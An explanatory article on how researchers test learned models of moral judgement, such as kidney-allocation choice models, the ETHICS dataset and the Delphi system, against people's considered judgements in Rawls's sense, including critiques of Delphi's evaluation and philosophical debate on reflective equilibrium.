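# Testing learned models of moral judgement against people's considered judgements

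## What learned models of moral judgement and considered judgements are

A learned model of moral judgement is a computer system that takes a description of a case and returns a moral verdict. It learns to do this from examples of people's judgements, rather than following hand-written moral rules. The verdict may be a word such as "wrong" or "permissible", a rating on a scale, or a choice between two people who need the same thing. Researchers have built such models to break ties in organ allocation, to study what drives people's moral opinions, and in the hope of steering what chatbots write.

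A learned model's moral verdicts need checking whatever the model is used for, and the obvious check is to compare them with people's own. But the same person judges worse when tired, rushed, misinformed or personally involved. Philosophers call a moral judgement made under good conditions a "considered judgement", and testing a model against considered judgements is harder than testing it against whatever answers people give in a survey.

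Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two young children. Comparisons like this are common in the field. Years gained and dependants work well together because, as *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of experiments on kidney choices, points out, they give a transplant different kinds of value, so an experimenter can vary either one without implying anything about the other. The choice is also hard. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between a patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependants and one who would gain 10 years and had one elderly dependant. The patients also differed somewhat in weight, waiting time and working hours. Participants chose the patient with the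 dependant 53% of the time.

Suppose a researcher asks a hundred people about A and B, and 55 pick B. "B" becomes the case's label, the human verdict attached to it in a dataset. (A researcher who wants a model of one particular person uses that person's answer instead.) Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to bring its verdicts on the labelled cases as close to the labels as possible. A good fit on those cases proves little, since a list of the cases and their labels would fit perfectly. So the researcher keeps some labelled cases, called held-out cases, out of training and uses them only for the test.

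| Case | Patient | Years gained | Young children | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 0 | | |
| | B | 10 | 2 | B | training |
| 2 | C | 5 | 3 | C | held out |
| | D | 15 | 1 | | |

If the researcher changes the model because it got C and D wrong, that pair is no longer held out, because it has in effect joined the training data. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the testing routine in its simplest form: train on 90% of the scenarios, test on the other 10%, revise the model, and then test again on a completely new set.

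### Three kinds of model

The simplest kind is a choice model, which sees only a short list of features. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe each kidney patient by eight of them, among them years gained, child dependants, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Each feature F has a weight β, and the weights turn the differences between the patients into odds:

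ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F · (A_F − B_F)

In this example, training has produced a weight of 0.1 for each year gained and 0.6 for each child. (These values and the labels in the table are invented.) A is ahead by ten years, which adds 1.0, and behind by two children, which subtracts 1.2. The sum is −0.2, which gives a 45% chance that a person picks A and a 55% chance that they pick B, so the verdict is B.

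For the held-out pair, C trails D by ten years and leads by two children, so the sum is +0.2 and the verdict is C, again at 55%. Neither C nor D appeared in the training data, but the model uses only the differences between patients, so it treats the pair as A and B with the places swapped. This lets it generalise to new pairs, but it can also lead to mistakes. Many people would think that the step from no children to two matters more than the step from one to three, yet the model treats them the same. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give a harsher example that a plain weighted sum cannot express: having many children may count in a patient's favour, but count for nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

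How do the weights come out of people's choices? Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, work through a toy case with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers about each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Their method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every patient a score p and sets the chance that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which imply 64, 71 and 59 wins. The match is close but not exact, because only the ratios between scores matter, and that leaves two adjustable numbers to fit three results. (Write each score as e raised to a weighted sum of features, and this becomes the formula above.)

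Such scores record how reliably people choose one patient over another, so a trivial advantage that everybody notices could produce a huge ratio. In Freedman and colleagues' survey of 289 people, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the runner-up, the same patient with skin cancer in remission, scored 0.24. The researchers warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as morally important.

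A second kind of model takes sentences as input. The best-known dataset for training one is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled from more than 130,000 examples in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For its section on everyday morality, paid online workers wrote pairs of very short first-person stories, in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one story but not in the other. Longer stories came from Reddit. The model is a neural network already trained on a large body of ordinary text. It converts the words of a story into numbers and passes them through many layers of weights to produce a probability that the act was wrong. Training adjusts the weights to move this probability towards the story's label. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 13,910 of these stories for development and kept 7,849 for testing, about half of them in a deliberately harder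 set.

Nobody specifies which features matter, so the network has to learn from the words that taking a penny off the street is fine and taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg identify two drawbacks of learning this way. The network needs a great deal of data, since any word might turn out to be relevant, and it is hard to say why it gave a verdict, whereas anyone can inspect the weight on dependants in a choice model.

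The labels in ETHICS also come mostly from cases on which people agree. Other workers relabelled each story, and the team removed those that drew much disagreement. It also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. A story with a 55–45 split like the one over A and B would probably have been removed.

General language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on enormous amounts of text and on people's ratings of their answers, without any particular set of moral cases in view. To get a verdict, one describes the case and asks. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, since superseded, on 14 pairs of kidney patients that human participants had judged earlier. It ran the whole series 60 times per model because a model's answer to the same question can vary by chance. When two patients differed only in dependants, most people chose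 the one with more. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Across all pairs, 17% of human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to about 6% for the models in the paper's tally.

These kinds of model can be combined. Dickerson and colleagues also took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller language models on the first 30 and tested them on the remaining ten. The best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% correct. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no splits on the patients' features, reached 78% after training on those decisions alone. So with three features per patient, the language model's earlier training on text gave it no advantage in accuracy over the tree. Unlike the tree, though, the language model can also judge other kinds of cases,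 such as one about a wallet on the street.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon woken by the hospital at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, the kidney was deteriorating, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would get it. The surgeon was still groggy, had no time to read the charts, and was presumably fonder of some patients than of others. The surgeon's decision was a moral judgement, but it would be odd to treat it as the standard that a model has to meet.

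The better sort of judgement is called a considered judgement, a term from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In 1971 he defined considered judgements as those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry reduces the conditions to having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. The surgeon had the ability and perhaps the desire. The definition restricts how somebody reaches a judgement but not its content, so two people can hold opposite considered judgements about A and B.

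For Rawls these judgements were a starting point. Someone who would give the kidney to B might also accept the principle that scarce organs should go where they add the most years of life, which favours A. They can give up the principle, amend it to count benefits to the children, or keep it and change their mind about B. Any of these changes may lead them to reconsider their judgements of other cases. They reach reflective equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree, after they have adjusted both in light of the relevant arguments. Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and versions of the method differ in how much the initial judgements may change.

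### What a model could be meant to match

Saying that a model judges well can mean at least three things: that its verdicts match what people say now, that they match what those people would say after reflection, or that they are in fact right. Much confusion comes from measuring one of these and reporting the result as if it were another.

Most of the work above targets what people say now, which is the easiest to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues write of predicting widespread moral judgements. Dickerson and colleagues hold that choices about who should get a kidney often have no single correct answer, so they compare a model with the full range of human responses. Filtering labels by agreement, as in ETHICS, still targets what people say now, because it keeps the cases on which they currently agree, and people can agree without having thought about a case.

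It is harder to predict what people would say after reflection, because nobody has reflected on most cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI that predicts how people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their precedent is US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's argument in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts about it. They suggest estimating such shifts by giving participants different amounts of information about the same patients and measuring how their answers change, though they had not tried out all their proposals. Rawls's idea of equilibrium also requires people to compare their judgements with general principles, which a well-informed and unbiased person may never have done.

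No dataset contains the truth about what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explicitly decline to build a machine that tells people what is "really and truly moral", and treat the judgements of idealised people as evidence about it that may mislead. That seems sensible, because someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions, be confident, and still be badly wrong. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, draws a related line between descriptive ethics, which studies what people do judge, and prescriptive ethics, which concerns what they should do. A model's makers can cross that line without changing its code if they start presenting its predictions as advice.

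The kidney example shows how a model can match people's present answers but miss their reflective ones. With weights of 0.1 per year and 0.6 per child, the choice model outputs B and then C. Both verdicts match the survey, including the one on the held-out case, so the model passes. Suppose the same hundred people then take time to reflect and hear the objection that counting children gives childless patients a lesser claim to medical care. Many find it convincing, and the weight that best fits their answers falls from 0.6 to 0.2 per child. For A against B the sum becomes 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and 65% now choose A. By the same arithmetic, 65% choose D over C. The model still outputs B and C, so it gets the majority's reflective answer wrong in both cases.

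More held-out data from the original survey would not have revealed the problem, because those labels came from the same people in the same frame of mind as the training labels. The shift is hypothetical but plausible. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people what a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account, dependants came up 18 times as something it ought to consider and five times as something it ought not to. People could also have shifted the other way and come to give children more weight.

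People sometimes answer the same question about kidney allocation differently on different days, and their answers alone don't show why. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should then follow the earlier answer, the later one, some average, or neither. They think it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was merely tired or distracted.

Anyone running such a test faces three questions. The first is which judgements to test against, since different models would pass depending on whether the test used the hundred quick answers about A and B or the hundred slow ones. The second is how to score the match. This includes whether a model that outputs B every time agrees with people who split 55 to 45, and whether it deserves credit for picking B if it did so because of the order in which the patients appeared. The third is what to do when a model and a considered judgement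 disagree. In reflective equilibrium, the judgement can also be revised, so somebody has to decide when to revise it and when to mark the model wrong.

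## The Delphi model, and how it was tested

Delphi is a neural network that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral verdict in a few words. For "helping a friend" it returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news", "it's bad". Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put a version online in 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

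Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, present Delphi as a way to carry out a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would show many moral cases to many people, look for patterns in their judgements, and state the patterns as general principles that also cover new cases. Rawls never tried it. The team's journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), argues that online workers and neural networks now make it practical. The researchers preferred examples to hand-written rules because they thought AI systems handled abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as when a lie would spare somebody's feelings. They also wanted to keep their own values out of the model as far as they could.

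Delphi matches Rawls's approach only in part. It learns patterns and extends them to new cases, but it does not produce explicit principles. What it has learned is stored in 11 billion numerical weights, which nobody can read as a moral theory. Rawls also set conditions on who could serve as a judge, and the team did not apply them.

### The data, the judges and the model

Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples in a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues built by merging existing datasets. By far the largest was Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers read everyday situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. The workers then wrote rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am.

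A program turned these rules into training examples, often several from one rule. It could present the action alone, rephrase it as a question, or add the situation that had prompted it. It also reversed rules, so that one rule produced both "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" for Delphi to accept and "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" for it to reject. The 1.7 million examples therefore represent a smaller number of human judgements. About 87% of them come from Social Chemistry, which contains 292,000 rules of thumb.

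The team derived some of the other labels from existing datasets. In Moral Stories, workers had written one action that follows a given norm and one that breaks it, and the team labelled the first "good" and the second "bad". In another dataset, workers had marked social media posts as offensive or harmless. The team turned each post into the act of posting it, and labelled the act "bad" if the post was offensive. About 21,000 more examples came from the short stories in ETHICS.

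The judges were mostly educated white Americans working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Delphi's mistakes reflect the judges' background. For example, it answers "it's normal" for eating with your left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

The network began as T5, a language model from Google. Other researchers had trained T5 further on questions about common sense to produce a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on plain facts. For example, a person has to know what electricity does to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained UNICORN on 1.39 million Norm Bank examples and kept about 280,000 back, half for development and half for testing. For an act, Delphi returns one of three classes (good, bad, or "discretionary",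 meaning up to the person) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement, it returns agreement or disagreement, also with a phrase.

### Agreement on held-out cases

The headline result is that Delphi agreed with people 92.8% of the time on cases it had not seen in training. Jiang and colleagues describe this in the journal article as a match with the workers' labels. The detailed results in the 2021 paper point to something looser:

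| Case | What counts as correct | Delphi | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Same class out of three | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Act | Same side: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Act | Workers find the phrase plausible | 91.2% | |
| Statement | Same answer: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Statement | Workers find the phrase plausible | 94.3% | |

The two plausibility scores average 92.8%. To get them, the team showed each of Delphi's phrases to three new workers, asked whether it was a plausible verdict, and took the majority answer. This test is easier to pass than matching a label, because a person can find a verdict plausible without sharing it. For example, someone who would give the kidney to patient A may well accept "B" as a reasonable answer.

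These are also development cases, which the team used to decide when to stop training, so they were not strictly held out. This made no difference here, since the corresponding figure on the test cases was 93.0%.

On label matching, Delphi was right 93.5% of the time when it only had to say whether an act was bad, but 80.4% of the time when it had three classes to choose from. The gap of 13 points consists entirely of acts where Delphi confused "good" with "discretionary". This confusion hardly matters for eating apples, the team's example, but it matters more for something like donating a kidney to a stranger, where the difference between admirable and merely allowed is important. Delphi's 98.0% on statements is partly due to how the team made them, since many of the false ones came from swapping a word like "kind" for its opposite.

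Jiang and colleagues also ran the test on general language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. The researchers concluded that general training had not fully taught these models to predict moral judgements.

That reading was reasonable at the time, but the comparison was uneven. Delphi had trained on more than a million examples in Norm Bank's own style, while GPT-4 was given none in its prompt. GPT-3 with 30 examples scored higher than the much stronger GPT-4 with none. So part of the gap probably came from Delphi's training on how Norm Bank's workers phrase and sort their verdicts, which has little to do with morality. The 60.2% is also not quite comparable with the other results, because it averages two label-matching scores, while the 82.8% averages two plausibility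 scores. Delphi also needed surprisingly little of its data. In a separate experiment, training on 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400, gave 86.9% accuracy, and training on the full set raised this only to 93.2%.

Both GPT models are long out of date, so 79.5% doesn't indicate how well a current model would do on Norm Bank. But examples have remained important. In the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, the newer Qwen-3-14B also needed training on people's choices to do well.

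### Cases with added context

A model could do well on Norm Bank by reacting to single words, such as "steal" or "help". To check for this, the team wrote 259 new cases by starting with a simple act and adding or changing details. For instance, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but it is fine if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got both cases right, whereas GPT-3 gave a negative judgement both times.

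Delphi scored 88.7% on these cases. GPT-3 scored 72.6% with 30 examples in its prompt and 75.4% with three. The journal article reports a lead of 16.1 points, which compares Delphi with the weaker GPT-3 result. Its lead over the better result is 13.3 points, which is still clear. Jiang and colleagues also tested how adding a detail changed Delphi's verdicts. The verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's judgements, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

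This is better evidence than the headline figure that Delphi's verdicts depend on what happens in a case. But 259 is a small number, the researchers chose the details, and many of their published examples add a detail that should change the verdict. Several of the failures in the 2021 paper involve details that should not change it. Delphi rated practising the drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated killing a bear or a cute bear as wrong, but made a mistake when the bear was ugly. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Adding a positive phrase could also produce the wrong verdict, as when Delphi rated genocide as wrong but acceptable "if it creates jobs".

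A person who gave these answers would take most of them back after noticing that they were inconsistent, but Delphi has no step for comparing its verdicts.

### The human rights test

The researchers expected Delphi to absorb its judges' prejudices, so they designed a test to detect these prejudices. They combined each of 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 descriptions of people, such as "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea". This gave 8,094 statements of the form "poor people have the right to own property". The declaration gives its rights to everyone, so the researchers counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with a statement.

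Delphi made an error in 1.3% of cases, or about 105 statements. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, 2.96% for continents of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Delphi also denied rights to some privileged groups, including rich people and beautiful people, though less often than to marginalised groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention such traits except to criticise privilege.

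Then they changed the wording to "poor people should have the right to own property", and the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 statements. The original sentence can mean either that poor people have a moral claim to own property or that the law and the police where they live protect that claim. On the second reading, it may be correct to deny that people from North Korea have some right. Most of the original errors therefore don't show that Delphi had learned a bias against any group. The few that remained after the change of wording, for homeless people and North Koreans among others, are harder to dismiss, although the researchers acknowledge that Delphi may have misinterpreted some of the sentences.

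A low error rate is also easy to get on this test. A model that agreed with everything would make no errors on statements phrased as rights and would fail only on those phrased as violations, such as the ones about people being held in slavery. So the differences between groups are more informative than the overall error rate.

### Two attempts to correct Delphi

The researchers first tried to correct Delphi by adding training data. They selected 78,131 queries that the public had sent to Delphi, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. They showed workers each query with Delphi's answer and asked them to correct it if it was wrong. At least three workers reviewed each query, and when the workers disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers. They then trained a model called Delphi+ on the resulting 200,000 or so labels together with Norm Bank.

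Delphi+ made errors on 0.68% of the human rights statements, about half Delphi's rate, and on 0.14% of the "should" versions. Its accuracy on Norm Bank hardly changed. The improvement was largest for wealth and class, where errors fell from 6.07% to 2.02%, but for religious groups errors rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. The researchers used the same statements they had used to test Delphi. A fresh set would have made it clearer whether the new labels had reduced prejudice in general.

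The second correction, Delphi-Hybrid, leaves the network unchanged and checks its verdicts against each other and against rules. For example, Delphi judged the query "mass genocide for greater good" to be neutral. To check that verdict, a language model paraphrases the query and a program splits it into parts. Delphi then judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts separately.

The system also derives verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", which the team took from the American philosopher Bernard Gert. To apply them, the system uses another model that infers what an event normally involves. For killing a bear, this might include having a gun and wanting to protect yourself. The system then searches these inferences for words connected with each rule.

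Slightly simplified, the verdicts in this example are:

| Verdict | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Mass genocide for greater good" is neutral | Delphi, original query | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in the name of the greater good" is bad | Delphi, rewritten query | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" is bad | Delphi, rewritten query | 3 |
| "Mass genocide" is bad | Delphi, part of the query | 1 |
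| "Achieve a greater good" is good | Delphi, part of the query | 1 |
| The act breaks "do not kill", so it is bad | Rule | 1 |

These verdicts become the points of a graph, and the system draws a line between any two that cannot both be right. For example, two wordings of the same act must get the same verdict. Praising the goal, however, is compatible with condemning the means. If the neutral verdict in the first row conflicts in this way with each of the four "bad" verdicts, and there are no other conflicts, the graph has six points and four lines.

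The system now has to choose which verdicts to throw out. Dropping a verdict costs its weight, and leaving a conflict unresolved costs 1. If x_i is 1 for a verdict that stays and 0 for one that goes, and w_i is its weight, the system looks for the choice that minimises

Σ w_i · (1 − x_i) + (number of conflicting pairs in which both verdicts stay)

Jiang and colleagues write this the other way round, as a total to be maximised, but the best choice is the same. For the genocide query, the main options are:

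- Keep everything. All four conflicts remain, so the cost is 4.
- Drop the neutral verdict. This costs 3 and leaves no conflicts, for a total of 3.
- Drop the verdict on "mass genocide" and the one from the rule. This costs 2 and leaves two conflicts, for a total of 4.
- Drop all four "bad" verdicts. This leaves no conflicts but costs 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8.

The simplest option is to drop the neutral verdict. Of the remaining five, four are "bad" and one is "good", so the majority verdict is "bad".

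The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on Norm Bank. Unlike the network alone, it also records which verdicts it dropped and why.

Jiang and colleagues offer the hybrid as a first step towards reflective equilibrium, since it can discard either a case verdict or the output of a rule. The resemblance is fairly thin, because neither a discarded rule nor the network that made the mistake is changed before the next query. The weights are also odd from a moral point of view. The verdict that genocide is wrong is about as good a candidate for a provisional fixed point as there is, yet it has a weight of 1, while Delphi's mistaken verdict on the full query has a weight of 3. The mistake would have survived if only two "bad" verdicts had contradicted it. The researchers set the weights by trying them on development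 cases, so clashes between rules and verdicts are settled by whichever weights best reproduced the workers' labels.

### Was Delphi describing morality or prescribing it?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the fullest criticism of the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, which examined the first version of the Delphi paper. They regard any such model as "unsafe at any accuracy", so better scores would not have answered their objection.

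Their case is partly about the data. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, presumably because of a religious rule in the first case and medical advice in the second. A high score on such material partly measures something other than moral judgement.

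They mainly object to averaging people's moral judgements. In a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. Averaging can work here because an ox has a weight that anyone can check, but Talat and colleagues deny that morality is like this. They point out that discrimination against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe, and that a model trained on opinion there could learn to treat it as correct. People once defended slavery just as widely. Views like these changed because some people argued against the majority, and a model that returns the common verdict gives nobody a chance to argue.

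Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgements, whether or not those judgements are right. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them. They also say that Delphi should not give anyone moral advice. They leave open whether moral truths exist, but suggest that if they do, averaging many judgements might bring us closer to them, much as averaging guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar. This only works if people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that most of the judges share, and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi has absorbed such prejudices.

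The descriptive reply seems right that someone can give a moral verdict without prescribing anything. Talat and colleagues hold that giving one is prescriptive whatever the context, but a lawyer can predict that a court will convict without thinking that it should. The lawyer, however, says that this is a prediction, and the World Values Survey reports how people in each country answered. Delphi returns "it's wrong" without showing who thinks so or how many people disagree, so a reader will naturally take it as a moral claim.

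The human rights test is harder to reconcile with the reply. If Delphi's job is to predict what American online workers think, then the correct answer to "homeless people have the right to equal pay" is whatever those workers would say, but nobody asked them. The researchers instead compared Delphi with the declaration and counted every difference as an error, which makes sense only if the declaration is right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used prescriptive standards in evaluation, and note that the declaration rules out the opinion of anyone who supports slavery. They also consider it prescriptive to treat majority votes as correct answers.

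The prescriptive standard shaped the models as well as their evaluation. Concern about prejudice guided which queries went into Delphi+, although workers still supplied the labels, and in the hybrid system, Gert's rules can overturn what the network learned from workers. Both changes may well improve a model that is supposed to give good verdicts, but a purely descriptive model of prejudiced people ought to reproduce their prejudices.

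Asking a sample of workers to judge the same 8,094 statements could have kept the two aims apart. If the workers upheld a right for homeless people that Delphi denied, then Delphi had described their views wrongly and needed fixing on anyone's view. If the workers also denied the right, then Delphi had described their views accurately, and the fault revealed by comparison with the declaration would lie with the workers.

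## Which moral judgements count as considered

Delphi's builders hoped to carry out the procedure that Rawls proposed in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), but they did not apply its conditions on judges. Rawls modelled the procedure on the work of logicians, who look for the principles behind the conclusions that sensible people draw from evidence. To do the same for decisions about conflicts of interest, he had to identify the sensible people, and their better decisions, without already knowing which principles were right. He therefore wrote one list of conditions for the judge and another for the judgement.

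### The 1951 conditions

For Rawls, a competent judge is at least normally intelligent, knows what an average person knows about the world, and knows the particular facts of the case. They are reasonable, meaning they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to change their mind, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. They have experienced those interests or can imagine them well, and they give each one as much care as if it were their own.

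Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, take Rawls's notion of a competent judge to cover any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education. Rawls deliberately defined competence without reference to what judges decide or which principles they hold. If competent people were by definition those who follow the right principles, the fact that they follow them would be no evidence for the principles.

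Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls narrowed things further. A competent judge's judgement counts as considered when:

- the judge will not suffer for it, for example through punishment for deciding one way
- the judge does not stand to gain from it personally
- the case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult
- the judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side
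- the judge feels certain of it
- competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places
- the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls excluded judgements influenced by fear, self-interest or ignorance, which are familiar causes of error. More surprisingly, he also required agreement, because he thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement when competent people disagree about it. If a third of them decide a case one way, a third the other way and a third cannot decide, then nobody has a considered judgement about that case. By this standard there is probably no considered judgement about patients A and B, and so no label for a model to match.

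The ban on invented cases would remove much more, including every made-up pair of kidney patients and all the very short stories in ETHICS. Rawls's reason for the ban, that people should judge problems they know and have had a chance to think about, doesn't quite support it. A made-up story about a broken promise is familiar to everyone, while a real decision about a kidney is new to nearly everyone who has to make it. Someone building a test could reasonably prefer familiar cases without banning invented ones.

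The condition about principles still allows a judge to study the facts, think through the effects of each option, and even use a common-sense rule such as that people should keep their promises. Rawls meant the condition to prevent circular reasoning. Suppose a survey participant believes that kidneys should always go where they add the most years of life, and answers every question accordingly. A choice model fitted to these answers will put all its weight on years. This result is not evidence for the principle, because the principle produced the answers.

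A similar circularity can arise when a model influences people's judgements. The workers who labelled data for Delphi+ saw Delphi's answer before giving their own. A worker who accepts a plausible answer may not have judged the case independently, and the label then partly repeats the model's output. The same thing happens if a worker asks a chatbot what to answer.

### The 1971 conditions

Rawls's later definition, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is shorter and much easier to satisfy. It requires ability, opportunity and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each: being reasonably well informed, not being scared or upset, and not standing to gain or lose from the result. Rechnitzer and Schmidt add, from the same pages of Rawls, that the person should be fairly confident in the judgement or hold it steadily over some time.

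This list no longer explicitly requires a competent judge. It also drops the ban on invented cases, the ban on applying principles, and the need for other people to agree. If all hundred people in the survey about A and B met the 1971 conditions, there would be 55 considered judgements for B and 45 for A, whereas the 1951 conditions gave none. A researcher who reduces them to the single label "B" discards 45 judgements that meet the same conditions as the other 55.

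Rawls also came to accept considered judgements at any level of generality. Both "racial discrimination is unjust" and "a kidney policy should ignore dependants" can be considered judgements. A participant's considered judgement about policy may therefore contradict their considered judgement about A and B. A test that uses only cases would not reveal the conflict.

In 1979 Norman Daniels, the American philosopher who did the most to develop Rawls's method, concluded that a considered judgement resembles a piece of theory more than an observation, and that its support comes mainly from reasons and less from the conditions in which somebody made it. When a witness says that a traffic light was red, we ask how far away they stood and whether it was foggy. When someone says that a particular patient should get a kidney, we ask why, and we expect reasons.

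Daniels's account differs sharply from Rawls's 1951 paper, where a considered judgement states which interest should win and gives no reasons. The two accounts also call for different data. A researcher using Rawls's account should record whether the participant was informed, calm and impartial, while one using Daniels's should also ask for reasons and see whether the judgement survives an objection. If a rested and impartial participant answers only "B", the answer could meet Rawls's conditions but would provide little evidence about whether it meets Daniels's.

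### Hesitant judgements

Rawls said in 1971 that we can discard judgements people are unsure of. He had argued in 1951 that it is more useful to study judgements that seem right to the people who make them than ones that seem confused even to them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a milder view, that a theory would ideally account for all our judgements, but dropping the hesitant ones is a compromise we make because nobody can consider them all.

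Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, objected in 1982 that people will probably reject a hesitant judgement later, when they compare it with their other beliefs, but that this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. In an example from the Stanford entry, someone has firm far-right convictions but also feels, without much confidence, that equality and liberty have some merit. A rule against hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have corrected this person's views.

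Carl Knight adds in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) that many hesitant judgements can together outweigh a firm one. Some arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that a kidney policy should ignore children, which is odds of 9 to 1. They then consider six pairs of patients, and each time they lean 60–40 towards counting the children, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the six leanings are independent pieces of evidence, their odds multiply:

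1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, and 11.4 / 9 ≈ 1.27

The person should now be about 56% confident that children should count. But if all six leanings come from a single fondness for children, they provide little more evidence than one would, and 1.5 is much less than 9. The calculation also assumes that people's confidence matches how often they are right, which is doubtful in ethics. So Knight's point holds for hesitant judgements from different sources, but much less for repeated versions of the same feeling.

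In reflective equilibrium, a person weighs a doubtful judgement against everything else they believe, and often drops it. A test set's labels are treated as correct without this reconsideration, and hesitant labels count as much as confident ones. Deleting the hesitant labels would leave a test made of easy cases. A researcher can avoid both problems by asking participants how sure they are and reporting the model's score on confident and hesitant labels separately.

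### Unjustified judgements

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined a person who sincerely judges that we are morally required to kill someone at random now and then. This person could be informed, calm, impartial and confident, so the judgement would count as considered. Kelly and McGrath argued that it could even survive reflective equilibrium, if the person adjusted all their other beliefs to fit it. They concluded that reflective equilibrium should start only from judgements that have some justification of their own.

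Scanlon and Kenneth Walden reject this kind of entry test. Walden holds that the process is supposed to settle what counts as a justified moral belief, so nobody can decide that beforehand. Scanlon holds that we should not privilege any class of judgements in advance or exclude any class of considered judgements.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt also defend the method against Kelly and McGrath. Somebody who believed in random killing would have to answer the arguments from human rights and the Golden Rule, both of which rest on many other firmly held judgements, and say whether others may kill them at random. It is hard to think of an argument for random killing with plausible premises. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit that they cannot prove that the judgement would fail, but they think it extremely unlikely to last. They also point out that a principle can look absurd and be right, as with Heisenberg's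 uncertainty principle.

This is a good defence of a long and demanding process of reflection. It doesn't work for a test set, where the judgement about random killing would be one of the labels and the model would lose a point for disagreeing with it. Kelly and McGrath's worry is therefore justified for test sets. But their remedy requires the researcher to decide which moral judgements have some justification, so a model that passes the resulting test has partly matched the researcher's own views. The comparison of Delphi with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a test of this kind.

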